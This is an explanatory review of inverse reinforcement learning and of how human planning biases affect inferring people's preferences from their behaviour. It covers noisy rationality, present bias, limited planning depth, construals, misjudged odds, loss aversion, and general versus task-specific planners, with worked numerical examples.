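# Human planning biases and task-specific heuristics in inferring what people want

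## How does one infer what people want from what they do?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means working out what someone wants from a record of what they do. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a designer writes down a numerical reward and a program searches for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write down the reward, but there are plenty of examples of people doing the task. Ng and Russell set out the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) with two uses in mind, teaching machines a skill by example and finding out what reward a natural system is pursuing. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), the largest published application is in Google Maps, where a model fitted to 110 million trips estimates how travellers weigh traffic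 and distance against hills, safety and scenery.

A machine that only has to copy a skill can be wrong about what its teacher wants, as long as the copy is good. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a good copy is not enough when the aim is to understand the person. The inferred wants then have to be the real ones, and human error matters a great deal.

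*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month before it is due, loses sleep trying to finish, and still misses the deadline. The natural explanation is that the student misjudged how long the writing would take, an error psychologists call the planning fallacy. Hardly anyone would conclude that the student wanted to lose sleep and miss the deadline. But the natural explanation relies on knowledge of how people go wrong, which the record of the student's actions doesn't contain. Without that knowledge, the behaviour fits both a student who underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier and one who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

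Attributing behavior to the wrong bias can be as bad as ignoring bias altogether. Suppose an observer decides that the student missed the deadline because they overvalue immediate rewards. The observer would then have to conclude that the student found the long nights of writing rewarding in themselves, and a machine built to help might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

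### Tasks, rewards, planners and policies

It helps to split behaviour into parts. A *task*, written $w$, is everything about the situation except what the person wants: the states they can be in, the actions open to them, and the transitions, which give the probability of each next state after each action. Shah and colleagues also include the number of steps available. For someone walking down a street in search of food, the states are positions on the street, the actions are steps one way or the other, and the transitions are close to certain.

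A *reward function*, $r$, is a number for each state and action that says how much the person wants it. A *policy*, $\pi$, is the behaviour itself: for each state, the probability of each action. What connects them is the *planner*, $D$, the procedure that turns a task and a reward function into a policy:

$$\pi = D(w, r)$$

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe the planner as what turns a person's reward function into a policy, and it includes all of the person's rationality and irrationality. A chess master and a beginner may have the same reward function, since both want to win, but very different planners. The term is a little misleading, because even a person who always takes the nearest food, with almost no planning, has a planner in this sense.

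In IRL the observer usually knows $w$, sees a sample of actions from $\pi$, and looks for an $r$ that makes the equation true. But the data don't include the planner $D$ either, and many pairs of planner and reward function produce the same policy, so the observer has to assume something about how the person plans. According to Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, standard methods as of November 2026 still assume that people add up reward over all future steps and then choose with a little randomness.

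### Noisy rationality

The simplest assumption is that people always take the best action, but it fails when someone does two different things in the same situation. A perfect planner would do that only if both actions were equally good.

The usual repair is *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality, which makes better actions exponentially more likely:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

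Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting perfectly ever after. It obeys

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $T$ gives the transition probabilities and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards by a constant proportion per step.

The noise parameter $\beta$ has a somewhat confusing name, because a higher value means less noise. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit they approach perfect maximisation. If one of two actions is worth 1 more than the other, the person takes it 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 95% of the time at $\beta = 3$. Large mistakes are rarer than small ones, which seems roughly right for people.

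What makes the formula so convenient is that it runs backwards. Taking logarithms gives

$$\ln \frac{P(a \mid s)}{P(a' \mid s)} = \beta\,[\,Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')\,]$$

so an observer who counts how often a person takes each action can read off the differences in value.

In a closely related model, the maximum-entropy version, the person allows for their own future mistakes. Skalse and Abate illustrate it with a traveller who takes a direct train instead of a slightly faster route because they might miss a connection. The basic formula is also widely used outside IRL. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, it converts those choices into a reward. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that practitioners typically keep $\beta$ fixed, which treats every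 departure from a person's real preferences as uniform random noise.

The formula describes a strange kind of person. As *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes, anyone who fitted it perfectly would have to know the exact value of every action. Such a person plans flawlessly and errs only when choosing an action.

### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Random slips of this kind do little harm to the inference. They fall in all directions, so with enough observations the frequencies stabilize and the inferred value differences are correct. A *planning bias* is a deviation from the best plan that recurs in the same direction, so more data only makes the observer more confident in a wrong answer. According to Laidlaw (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, noisy-rational models fail when a person's deviations are consistent over time and not independent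 of one another.

The student's error is the consistent kind. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) telephoned 37 psychology students in the last term of their honours thesis and asked when they would hand it in. The students predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5, excluding four who had still not finished two semesters later. Only 29.7% met their own prediction, whereas about half would have if the errors had fallen evenly in both directions. Fewer than half met even the date they gave when asked to assume that everything went as badly as it could. The predictions were still informative, since students who predicted longer times did take longer, with a correlation of .77. The forecasts therefore seem informative but shifted towards early dates, and surveying more students would measure that shift more precisely without removing it.

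An observer who predicts a person's actions well may still misunderstand what that person wants. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) describe a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model that treats the smoking as a preference may predict very well whether the person will smoke tomorrow without capturing their wish to quit.

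### A snack and a meal

The preferences an observer infers can depend heavily on how they assume the person plans. For example, someone going home each evening can stop nearby for a snack or walk farther for a meal, and takes the snack 80% of the time. An observer who assumes noisy rationality with $\beta = 1$ concludes from these four-to-one odds that the snack is worth $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ more than the meal. If the snack is worth 2, the meal is worth 0.61.

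Now suppose the person is noisily rational as before, but at the moment of choosing gives the distant meal only a quarter of its value $m$. Then $2 - m/4 = \ln 4$, so $m = 4(2 - \ln 4) \approx 2.45$. The person wants the meal more than the snack, even though they choose the snack four evenings in five.

| Assumed planner | Value of the meal, if the snack is worth 2 | What the person seems to prefer |
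|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2.00 | Neither |
| Noisily rational, $\beta = 0.5$ | −0.77 | Snack |
| Noisily rational, $\beta = 1$ | 0.61 | Snack |
| Noisily rational, $\beta = 2$ | 1.31 | Snack |
| Noisy, $\beta = 1$, meal counted at a quarter | 2.45 | Meal |

Changing the noise parameter does not correct the error, because for any positive $\beta$ the observer infers that the person prefers the option they take more often. Only the size of the inferred gap changes. More data does not help either. The standard error falls from about 0.25 after 100 evenings to about 0.025 after 10,000, but the estimate converges to 1.39, while the true difference is −0.45.

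This reversal does not always happen. If the person counts the meal at a quarter of its value, the meal is worth more than the snack only when the snack is worth more than about 1.85. If the snack is worth 1.5, the meal is worth 0.45, and the person really does prefer the snack. The noisily rational observer didn't need to know the snack's absolute value, because the formula used only differences. An observer who corrects for a bias does need to know it, and can't infer it from the four-to-one odds alone.

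The factor of a quarter may be a mistake that the person would regret, or the person may dislike walking, in which case the snack is the right choice. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that one cannot settle such questions from behaviour alone.

### What stays ambiguous even for a perfect planner

Besides bias, another obstacle is that different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which reward functions an observer cannot tell apart, even with unlimited data and a correct model of the planner.

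One is rescaling, since multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best. For a noisily rational person, the observer can infer only the product of $\beta$ and the rewards, because doubling all the rewards and halving $\beta$ leaves every probability unchanged. Fixing $\beta = 1$, as in the snack example, is therefore partly a choice of unit.

The other is *potential shaping*. Pick any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward for going from $s$ to $s'$ into

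$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose $\Phi$ is 3 at one street corner and 0 everywhere else. Then each arrival at the corner adds $3\gamma$ to the reward and each departure subtracts 3. The departure is counted one step later, so discounting makes the two cancel. (A step spent waiting at the corner counts as both an arrival and a departure.) Someone who starts at the corner loses 3 whatever they do next. Shaping therefore changes the rewards for particular steps but not the difference in total reward between any two plans. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that shaping never changes which policies are best, and that, without more knowledge of the task, changes beyond shaping and positive rescaling can change this.

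Skalse and Abate find that this ambiguity is harmless as long as the inferred reward function is used only in the task it was inferred from, but not necessarily in a new task. An observer who records rewards by state and action might assign the bonus to "walk north" because walking north used to lead to the corner. If the road closes, the bonus stays attached to walking north and distorts the prediction. Watching people in several tasks can help. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two tasks with sufficiently different transitions can determine the reward function up to a constant. However, this approach assumes that the planner is known.

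### The same problem in economics

Economists met this problem in the study of *dynamic discrete choice* before IRL had a name. They assume that a person always takes the best action, but that on each occasion every action gets a small extra value, called a shock, which the person knows and the observer cannot see. The person's choices therefore look random to the observer. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like with a longer tail on one side, the probability that an action is the best one is exactly the exponential formula of noisy rationality. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that this model and maximum-entropy IRL generate identical behaviour from the same rewards. No amount of data could therefore show whether a person who eats the meal one evening in five is making a mistake on those evenings or is hungrier.

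Economists also deal with potential shaping by assuming they know the reward of one action in each state. In a classic study of when to replace bus engines, that action is replacing the engine, and its cost is part of the model's specification. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed reward is wrong, a model can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still give wrong rewards and wrong predictions for new circumstances.

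The shocks do not correct the inference in the snack example. This framework treats each evening's choice as the best one given that evening's circumstances, so the snack's inferred value is still 1.39 higher on average. A habit of giving less weight to distant outcomes pushes every evening's choice in the same direction, and an observer who leaves that habit out of the planner will count it as part of what the person wants.

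## Which systematic biases do people show when they plan?

Psychologists have described far more biases than anyone has written down as mathematics. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, put some of them in order by starting from a perfect planner and altering one part of its calculation at a time. That calculation is the *Bellman equation*:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\,]$$

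Here $V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$ for someone who acts perfectly from then on. For each action, the planner adds the reward for the next step to the discounted value of the state it leads to, and averages this sum over the states it might lead to. It then keeps the highest average. (The part after the max is the $Q(s,a)$ of noisy rationality.) Since $V$ appears on both sides of the equation, the planner works in rounds. It starts with $V$ set to 0 everywhere, computes the right-hand side, uses the result as the new $V$, and repeats. Each round lets $V$ account for one more step of reward.

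People can depart from this calculation at almost every point. The table follows Chan and colleagues, except for the row on omitted details, which comes from psychological work on attention.

| Part of the equation | What replaces it | Pattern in people |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor $\gamma$ | A weight that falls steeply at first and slowly later | Present bias |
| Number of rounds | A few rounds, then stop | Limited planning depth |
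| Transitions $T$ | Transitions with some details left out | Simplified representations |
| Transitions $T$ | The right outcomes with the wrong probabilities | Misjudged odds and durations |
| Reward $r$ | A distorted reward, with losses enlarged | Loss aversion |
| The sum $r + \gamma V$ | The larger of the two | Neglect of duration |

Chan and colleagues used these formulas to simulate biased people and see what an observer would infer about them. Finding out whether real people plan this way takes experiments, and the formulas sometimes fit the psychology only loosely.

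### Present bias

Shah and colleagues write that people offered a choice between 100 dollars in 30 days and 110 dollars in 31 days typically choose the 110. Thirty days later, when the same offer has become 100 dollars now or 110 tomorrow, some of them take the 100.

A constant discount factor can't produce this. An extra day's wait multiplies the value by $\gamma$ whenever that day comes, so the comparison is always between 100 and $110\gamma$. Anyone with $\gamma$ above 0.91 waits in both cases, and anyone with a lower $\gamma$ takes the earlier money in both.

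*Hyperbolic discounting* replaces the constant factor with a weight of $1/(1+kd)$ for a reward at delay $d$, where $k$ sets how steep the curve is. With $k = 1$ and $d$ in days:

| When the person chooses | 100 dollars | 110 dollars a day later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the day itself | 100 / 1 = 100 | 110 / 2 = 55 | 100 |
| 30 days before | 100 / 31 = 3.23 | 110 / 32 = 3.44 | 110 |

A one-day delay halves the value of an immediate payment but takes only about 3% off the value of a payment that is a month away. The two options have equal value when the earlier payment is nine days away, since 100/10 and 110/11 are both 10. So for three weeks this person intends to wait for the larger payment, and then they change their mind. A $k$ of 1 is extreme (few people would give up half of a payment to get it a day sooner), but any $k$ above 0.1 produces a reversal.

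Economists often prefer a simpler version called *quasi-hyperbolic* or beta-delta discounting. It keeps a constant factor $\delta$ and multiplies everything that isn't immediate by a single penalty $b$, so the weights are $1,\; b\delta,\; b\delta^2,\; b\delta^3$ and so on. The usual symbol for the penalty is $\beta$, but $b$ avoids confusion with the noise parameter. With $b = 0.7$ and $\delta$ close to 1, the choice on the day is 100 against 77, and a month before it is 70 against 77. The same reversal occurs as before, but later, only when the 100 dollars are available immediately.

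A discount curve doesn't settle how someone plans, because their plan also depends on what they expect their future self to do. Evans and colleagues distinguish a *naive* planner, who assumes that their future self will weigh things as they do today, from a *sophisticated* one, who correctly predicts their own changes of mind. They illustrate the difference with two people looking for somewhere to eat. In a version with made-up numbers, a vegetarian café worth 21 is six steps away. A doughnut shop worth 10 is four steps away on the road to the café, and another branch of the same shop is three steps away in a different direction. Both people discount with $k = 1$ per step.

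Alice is naive. At the outset the café is worth 21/7 = 3 to her and the nearer doughnut shop 10/4 = 2.5, so she sets off for the café. On the way she reaches the door of another doughnut shop, where the doughnuts are worth 10 and the café, two steps further on, is worth only 21/3 = 7, so she goes in. Someone who wanted doughnuts from the start would have gone to the nearer shop. Beth has the same preferences but knows that she would go in too, so she values the short road as doughnuts after four steps, or 10/5 = 2. If a route that avoids the shop takes seven steps to reach the café, she takes it, because the café is then still worth 21/8, or about 2.6. If it takes eight, she goes to the nearer doughnut shop.

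The formulas for the two planners differ only in the delay each planner uses to predict its own next action. The naive planner keeps counting from today and uses delay $d+1$, while the sophisticated planner resets the delay to 0, as its future self will.

Chan and colleagues instead keep hyperbolic discounting inside the Bellman equation, by replacing $r + \gamma V(s')$ with $(r + V(s'))/(1 + kV(s'))$. For a single reward $x$ at delay $d$, the discounted value is $x/(1 + kdx)$, which is a hyperbola, but it doesn't produce the reversal. Each day of waiting applies the same increasing function to both options, so whichever is ahead stays ahead. At every distance, the person takes the 110 if $k$ is below about 0.0009 and the 100 if it is above. To reproduce the change of mind, a planner has to track how far each reward is from the moment of decision, as Alice and Beth do.

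People readily recognise this pattern in others. Evans and colleagues showed 120 people someone's earlier trips to the café, followed by a route like Alice's or Beth's, and asked them to rate explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. Participants gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for Alice and to avoiding temptation for Beth. The experiment measures how people explain behaviour, not how steeply anyone discounts future rewards.

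Whether present bias is an error depends partly on what kind of planner the person is. Alice made a mistake, because she predicted that she would eat at the café and she didn't. Beth has no false beliefs, but her present and future selves want different things, and her behaviour doesn't show which of them an observer should side with. The reversal over the 100 dollars can also be reasonable. Someone who suspects that tomorrow's payment may never arrive has a good reason to take cash today, but much less reason to distinguish between two promised payments a month away.

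### Limited planning depth

Someone who stops after $h$ rounds of the Bellman calculation considers only the next $h$ steps. Kim and colleagues prove that this differs from discounting future rewards more steeply. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a reward of 100 five steps away is worth about 3.1 now, more than an immediate reward of 1. A planner who looks only three steps ahead takes the 1, and would do so even if the distant reward were a million.

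People plan further ahead along some sequences of moves than others. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) had 46 volunteers use two keys to move between six boxes on a screen. Each move brought a gain of 140 or 20, a loss of 20, or a large loss of 70, 100 or 140 depending on the group. They had to plan two to eight moves at a time, and eight moves allow 256 sequences. On half the trials, they had to enter the whole sequence before seeing any of it played out.

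A model that searches every sequence to the end predicted 77% of the volunteers' choices. Huys and colleagues then let the search stop at each step with probability $g$, treating everything beyond that point as worth 0. This replaces $\gamma$ with $1-g$ in the Bellman equation. The change improved the fit, and allowing a separate $g$ after large losses improved it further. This second probability was higher for 40 of the 46 volunteers. People tended to stop thinking about a path once they met a big loss on it, even when a bigger gain came right after it. The best model, which also included an attraction to boxes that had given high rewards in the past, predicted 91% of choices.

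This *pruning* saves effort, and in the group with losses of 140 it did no harm, because an equally good path always avoided the loss. In the group with losses of 70 it led to much worse results, yet volunteers pruned just as much, which is why Huys and colleagues regard it as a reflex rather than a sensible way to save effort. People could overcome it in short problems. They took the best three-move path when it began with a loss of 70, but tended to miss the same three moves at the end of a five-move problem. Volunteers with more symptoms of low mood, all within the healthy range, pruned more.

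Instead of treating the rest of the path as worth nothing, a planner can fall back on experience. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, propose that people work out the first $h$ steps and then add a remembered value for the place they have reached:

$$Q(s,a) = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{h-1} r_{h-1} + \gamma^h\, Q_{\text{habit}}(s',a')$$

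With $h = 0$ this is pure habit, and with a large enough $h$ it is full planning. To find out which $h$ people use, Keramati and colleagues built a game with two choices per round. The first choice led to one of two middle states, and the second led from there to one of four end states. One end state held a point, which moved about every five rounds. Each choice had its usual result 70% of the time and an unusual one 30%.

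Rounds with unusual transitions show how far ahead a player plans. Suppose a player reaches the middle state they were aiming for, and an unusual transition then takes them to the end state with the point. A player who plans all the way to the end realises that this end state is easier to reach through the other middle state, and changes their first choice. A player who plans one step and then relies on habit remembers only that this middle state led to the point, so they aim for it again.

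Fifteen people had 2 seconds for each choice and another fifteen had 0.7 seconds. Both groups mixed full planning and one-step planning, and there is moderate evidence that the hurried group planned less deeply. Signs of full planning were weaker under time pressure, both after rounds that earned a point (p = 0.011) and after rounds that didn't (p = 0.027), but signs of one-step planning were stronger only after rounds that earned a point.

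Planning depth also changes with practice. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied a variant of noughts and crosses in which players try to get four in a row on a 4-by-9 board. They fitted each player's moves with a model that scores positions by the patterns on the board, explores the most promising continuations first, drops poor ones, and randomly leaves out some patterns. They measured planning depth as the length of the best line of play in the resulting search tree.

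Over five sessions, 30 people gained about 90 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. In the fitted models, deeper planning accounted for 36 of those points and fewer oversights for 46. Planning depth grew by about a quarter of a move per session, and it also grew among 1,000 users of a phone app over their first 100 games. In a separate experiment with limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, people with more time searched deeper but played no better, apparently because they also overlooked more.

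The direction of these changes in planning depth is better established than the depth itself. The model estimates that most players plan four to six moves ahead, which is more than they report. It often keeps searching after it has settled on a move, and a version that stops sooner gives lower estimates.

Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, predict instead that people search less deeply with practice, because looking ahead adds less as remembered values become more accurate. The two results may apply to different kinds of task. Four-in-a-row has around $10^{16}$ positions, so a player rarely meets the same one twice and has few remembered values to use, whereas someone walking home can draw on hundreds of earlier walks.

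People also seem to adjust how far ahead they plan to suit the problem. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) analysed 65 people who had 60 seconds to connect all the gems on a grid with one path, without crossing any point twice. Some of the 90 puzzles can be solved by always going to the nearest gem, while others require the player to plan up to eight gems ahead. Eluchans and colleagues compared each player's path, up to the first time they backtracked, with the paths of simulated planners that looked between one and eight gems ahead. In every group of puzzles, the planner that best matched the players' paths was the one that looked only as far ahead as the puzzles required.

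Some of that result may come from the study's design. If only a planner of depth 5 or more can solve a puzzle, anyone who solves it at the first attempt will resemble a deep planner, even if they found the path by looking at the overall shape. The 65 participants may also be unrepresentative, because they were the ones, out of 160 people who signed up, who stuck with at least 80 puzzles.

A shallow search is hard to describe as a preference about outcomes, because someone who never thought as far ahead as the fifth step hasn't rejected what was there. It isn't clearly an error either, since thinking takes time and effort, and stopping early is often the right decision. Pruning in the group with losses of 70 is the clearest mistake, because the volunteers understood the task, were paid partly by results, and still gave up money.

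### Simplified representations

People can also make a problem easier by leaving things out of it. A person crossing a living room may plan around the coffee table without thinking about the couch. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) call this simplified version of a task a *construal*. Their theory of *value-guided construal* predicts which details people will keep.

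The theory treats a task as a collection of causes and effects, such as "walking into the couch stops you". A construal $c$ is a subset of these. The person finds the best plan $\pi_c$ for the simplified task, and then has to carry it out in the real one, couch included. The value of the construal is

$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|$$

where $U(\pi_c)$ is how well the plan does in the real task and $|c|$ is the number of details the person has to keep in mind. In the Bellman equation, the person plans with simplified transitions $T_c$ in place of $T$, while the world goes on using $T$.

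Suppose the best route through a room takes 10 steps, and a plan loses 1 point for each step and 1 for each object the person keeps in mind. Forgetting the table would add 4 steps, and forgetting the lamp would add none because it isn't in the way. Keeping both in mind scores −10 − 2 = −12, keeping neither scores −14, and keeping only the table scores −11. So the person should notice the table and ignore the lamp. They should also ignore any object whose omission adds less than one step, even if they occasionally bump into one.

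Ho and colleagues tested this using mazes. In the first experiment, 161 people each steered a dot through 12 mazes with seven obstacles apiece, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. People mostly reported more awareness of obstacles that, according to the theory, had a greater than 50% chance of being in the construal, though there were many exceptions.

To rule out the simpler explanation that people remember whatever they pass, Ho and colleagues ran another experiment with mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best path but determined which path was best. After each maze, 78 people had to say which of two obstacles had been in it, and the theory predicted both their accuracy and their confidence. The researchers also gave the memory test to 88 people who had looked at the same patterns without solving them, and to 80 who had followed a trail of crumbs along someone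 else's path. What these groups remembered did not fully account for what the planners remembered, so some of the selection seems to come from planning itself.

The theory is odd as an account of what goes on in people's heads, because a person would first have to plan with all the details to find out which are safe to ignore, and that is more work than not simplifying. Ho and colleagues say that they describe the best construal, not how people find it. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that avoids this problem. The person starts with an almost empty mental picture and imagines moving towards the goal. At each imagined step they glance at what lies just ahead, add any object that is in the way, and gradually forget objects that have stopped mattering.

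Chen and colleagues reanalysed all nine maze experiments. Their just-in-time account and value-guided construal predicted memory almost equally well, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93. In two experiments where obstacles stayed hidden until people moved the mouse over them, the just-in-time account better predicted which obstacles people would inspect, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.95, against 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal. Value-guided construal implies that people leave out only what they can do without, whereas under the just-in-time account they may settle on the first route that works and never notice the obstacle or gap that would have made them choose differently.

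Habits of attention can also cause mistakes. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, extend the theory to include a bias towards or away from noticing certain kinds of object. They suggest that a driver from North Dakota has learned to look out for ice, while one from southern California may not notice it. Their simulated road has two patches of ice, where a car slips sideways 40% of the time and may hit a parked car. A perfect planner steers around both patches, a simulated driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice crosses one, and a driver with a strong bias crosses both. To an observer who assumes that the biased drivers saw the ice, they seem to like danger.

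Leaving out the ice is an error if the driver would have braked on noticing it, but leaving out the lamp is not an error in any useful sense. Neither omission is evidence of a preference about lamps or ice.

### Misjudged odds and durations

People can also get the probabilities wrong even when they have every relevant detail in mind, as in the planning fallacy. Buehler and colleagues' students predicted that they would finish their theses in 34 days on average, but they took 56. In a crude model where a student has the same chance of finishing on any given day, the predicted time corresponds to a daily chance of 2.9% and the actual time to 1.8%.

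This is a small change to $T$ in the Bellman equation, but it has large effects on behaviour. A student who wants a 70% chance of meeting a deadline will start 40 days ahead, which really gives only a 52% chance. They would need to start 66 days ahead. An observer who knows the true odds may well assume the student was content with them, and conclude that the deadline didn't matter much to the student.

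Shah and colleagues mention two familiar biases: people overestimate the probability of events that come to mind easily and of events that happened recently. Both depend heavily on context, so Shah and colleagues simulated simpler biases instead. Their *overconfident* planner exaggerates the chance of the most likely outcome, and their *underconfident* planner understates it. On a grid where each move may slip sideways, the overconfident planner walks right along the edge of a dangerous area, while the underconfident one makes a long detour.

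Chan and colleagues get the same effect by raising every probability to a power $n$ and rescaling so that they sum to 1. If a path along a ledge is safe 80% of the time, a person with $n = 2$ believes it is safe $0.64/(0.64+0.04) \approx 94\%$ of the time. Suppose the path saves 1 unit of effort and a fall is as bad as losing 10. The true expected loss is 2, which is more than the path saves, but this person expects to lose only 0.6 and takes it. An observer who assumes they know the true odds has to conclude that they consider a fall less bad than losing 5 units of effort.

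Chan and colleagues offer this formula as a model of the *illusion of control*, people's tendency to overestimate their influence over random events. It works for the ledge, where the person is aiming for the likely outcome, but it works poorly for a lottery. With $n = 2$, the formula reduces a 1% chance of winning to about 0.01%, while someone who believes in their lucky numbers presumably thinks their chance is higher than 1%.

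A formula for *optimism* does better there. It multiplies each probability by $e^{\omega(r + \gamma V)}$, so good outcomes seem more likely when $\omega$ is positive and bad ones when it is negative. For an even chance of gaining or losing 1, a person with $\omega = 1$ believes they have an 88% chance of winning. It matters which formula fits a person, because the two formulas shift the probabilities in opposite directions when a loss is likely and a win is unlikely.

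Of the biases in this section, wrong beliefs are the easiest to call errors, because events can prove them wrong. A missed date doesn't always show a wrong belief, since a student may name an early date as a target or to make a good impression. But those motives hardly explain why most of Buehler and colleagues' students missed even their worst-case dates.

### Distorted valuation of outcomes

*Loss aversion* means that people give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. In Huys and colleagues' experiment, volunteers treated large losses as about 1.4 times as bad as equal gains were good.

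The same experiment shows that pruning can be mistaken for loss aversion. Take a path that loses 100 and then wins 140, for a total of 40. Someone who stops thinking at the loss (pruning) values the path at −100, and so does someone who considers the whole path but feels the loss as if it were 240 (loss aversion). To separate the two, Huys and colleagues compared models across the whole set of paths. A model with loss aversion and no pruning did poorly, adding pruning to it helped, and adding loss aversion to the best pruning model did not. So most of what looked like loss aversion in this task was pruning.

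Chan and colleagues represent loss aversion by passing each reward through a function before the planner uses it:

$$f(r) = \begin{cases} \ln(1+r) & \text{for gains} \\ -c\,\ln(1+|r|) & \text{for losses} \end{cases}$$

The factor $c$ enlarges losses, and the logarithm makes people less sensitive to size, so that a gain of 200 feels only slightly better than a gain of 100. With $c = 1.4$ and no logarithm, a person would accept a coin toss that could lose 100 if it could also win 140. With the logarithm, the possible win would have to be about 640. Because the function applies to each step separately, a reward counts for more when it is split across steps. Ten gains of 10 count for 24 in total, while a single gain of 100 counts for 4.6.

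It is disputed whether this pattern is an error, partly because, as Chan and colleagues point out, a person who distorts rewards in this way behaves exactly like a perfect planner whose reward function is $f(r)$. If $r$ stands for money, the person is passing up money, but if it stands for how much things matter to them, and losing 100 does hurt more than winning 100 pleases, then they are planning perfectly well and the "distortion" is part of what they want. Present bias of the 100-or-110-dollar kind is different, because no fixed reward function with a constant discount makes both choices optimal.

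*Neglect of duration* is the tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment and pay little attention to how long it lasts. Chan and colleagues model it by changing the way the Bellman equation combines the present with the future. In its extreme form, the sum $r + \gamma V(s')$ becomes $\max\{r, V(s')\}$, so that only the best moment counts. An evening with four pleasant hours worth 3 each adds up to 12, and an evening with three empty hours and one worth 5 adds up to 5. A person who neglects duration chooses the second evening, because 5 is more than 3. (For painful experiences the formula would need a minimum, since the most intense moment is then the worst one.)

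Someone who plans this way may be forgetting how long three empty hours feel. Or they may care mostly about what they will remember afterwards, which would make the single good hour worth the wait.

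## Do people use one general planner or separate heuristics for separate tasks?

Psychologists measured most of these biases in one kind of task at a time, such as moving between boxes, solving mazes or finishing a thesis. An observer would like to study how a person plans in a task where the person's goal is already known, then use the result to interpret what that person does in other tasks. This works only if the person plans the same way in those tasks. Shah and colleagues assume that people do so across "sufficiently similar" tasks, which they call a strong assumption. They find it reasonable for variations of one task, but they expect different biases across different tasks because people may have *domain-specific heuristics*, rules of thumb that they use for only one kind of task.

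### Four positions

Each kind of task $k$, such as driving or shopping, has its own task description $w_k$, reward function $r_k$ and policy $\pi_k$. There are four main views of how a person arrives at $\pi_k$.

| Position | Formula | What an observer can carry over to a new kind of task |
|---|---|---|
| One general planner | $\pi_k = D(w_k, r_k)$ | The whole planner |
| Separate heuristics | $\pi_k = D_k(w_k, r_k)$ | Nothing |
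| One planner with varying settings | $\pi_k = D(w_k, r_k;\, \theta_k)$ | The form of the planner, but not its settings |
| A chooser among heuristics | $\pi_k = D_{m(f(w_k))}(w_k, r_k)$ | The stock of heuristics and the rule for choosing |

The settings $\theta_k$ could be a planning depth, a discount rate, a habit of attention, or the remembered values that people rely on after planning a few steps. In the last row, $f(w_k)$ lists features of the task that the person can see at a glance, such as the time available, and $m$ is the rule that picks a heuristic based on those features.

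Someone might think five moves ahead in a board game but buy the first acceptable jam they see in a supermarket. If they have separate heuristics, the two habits are unrelated. If they have one planner with varying settings, its planning depth is set to five in the game and one in the shop. If they choose between methods, they know both and use the quick one when little is at stake. If they have a single general planner, something about the two tasks must make the same procedure look thorough in one and hasty in the other.

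The formulas do little to distinguish the two views without a limit on how complicated a planner can be, because any collection of separate heuristics can be rewritten as one enormous planner that first checks the type of task. Shah and colleagues therefore also require the planner to be simple. The disagreement is then about how much of the procedure different tasks share.

### The adaptive toolbox

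The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues, including Peter Todd, have argued since the 1990s that people have an *adaptive toolbox*, a collection of simple rules that each work well in certain environments. Gigerenzer's *Embodied Heuristics* (2021) gives the example of an ant scout looking for a new nest. The scout walks around a crack in the rock for up to two minutes, leaving a scent trail. It leaves, then returns to walk around again and counts how often it crosses its own trail. Crossings are more frequent in smaller spaces, and 1.96 times as frequent in a site half the required size. The method is accurate and takes little effort, but it can only measure area.

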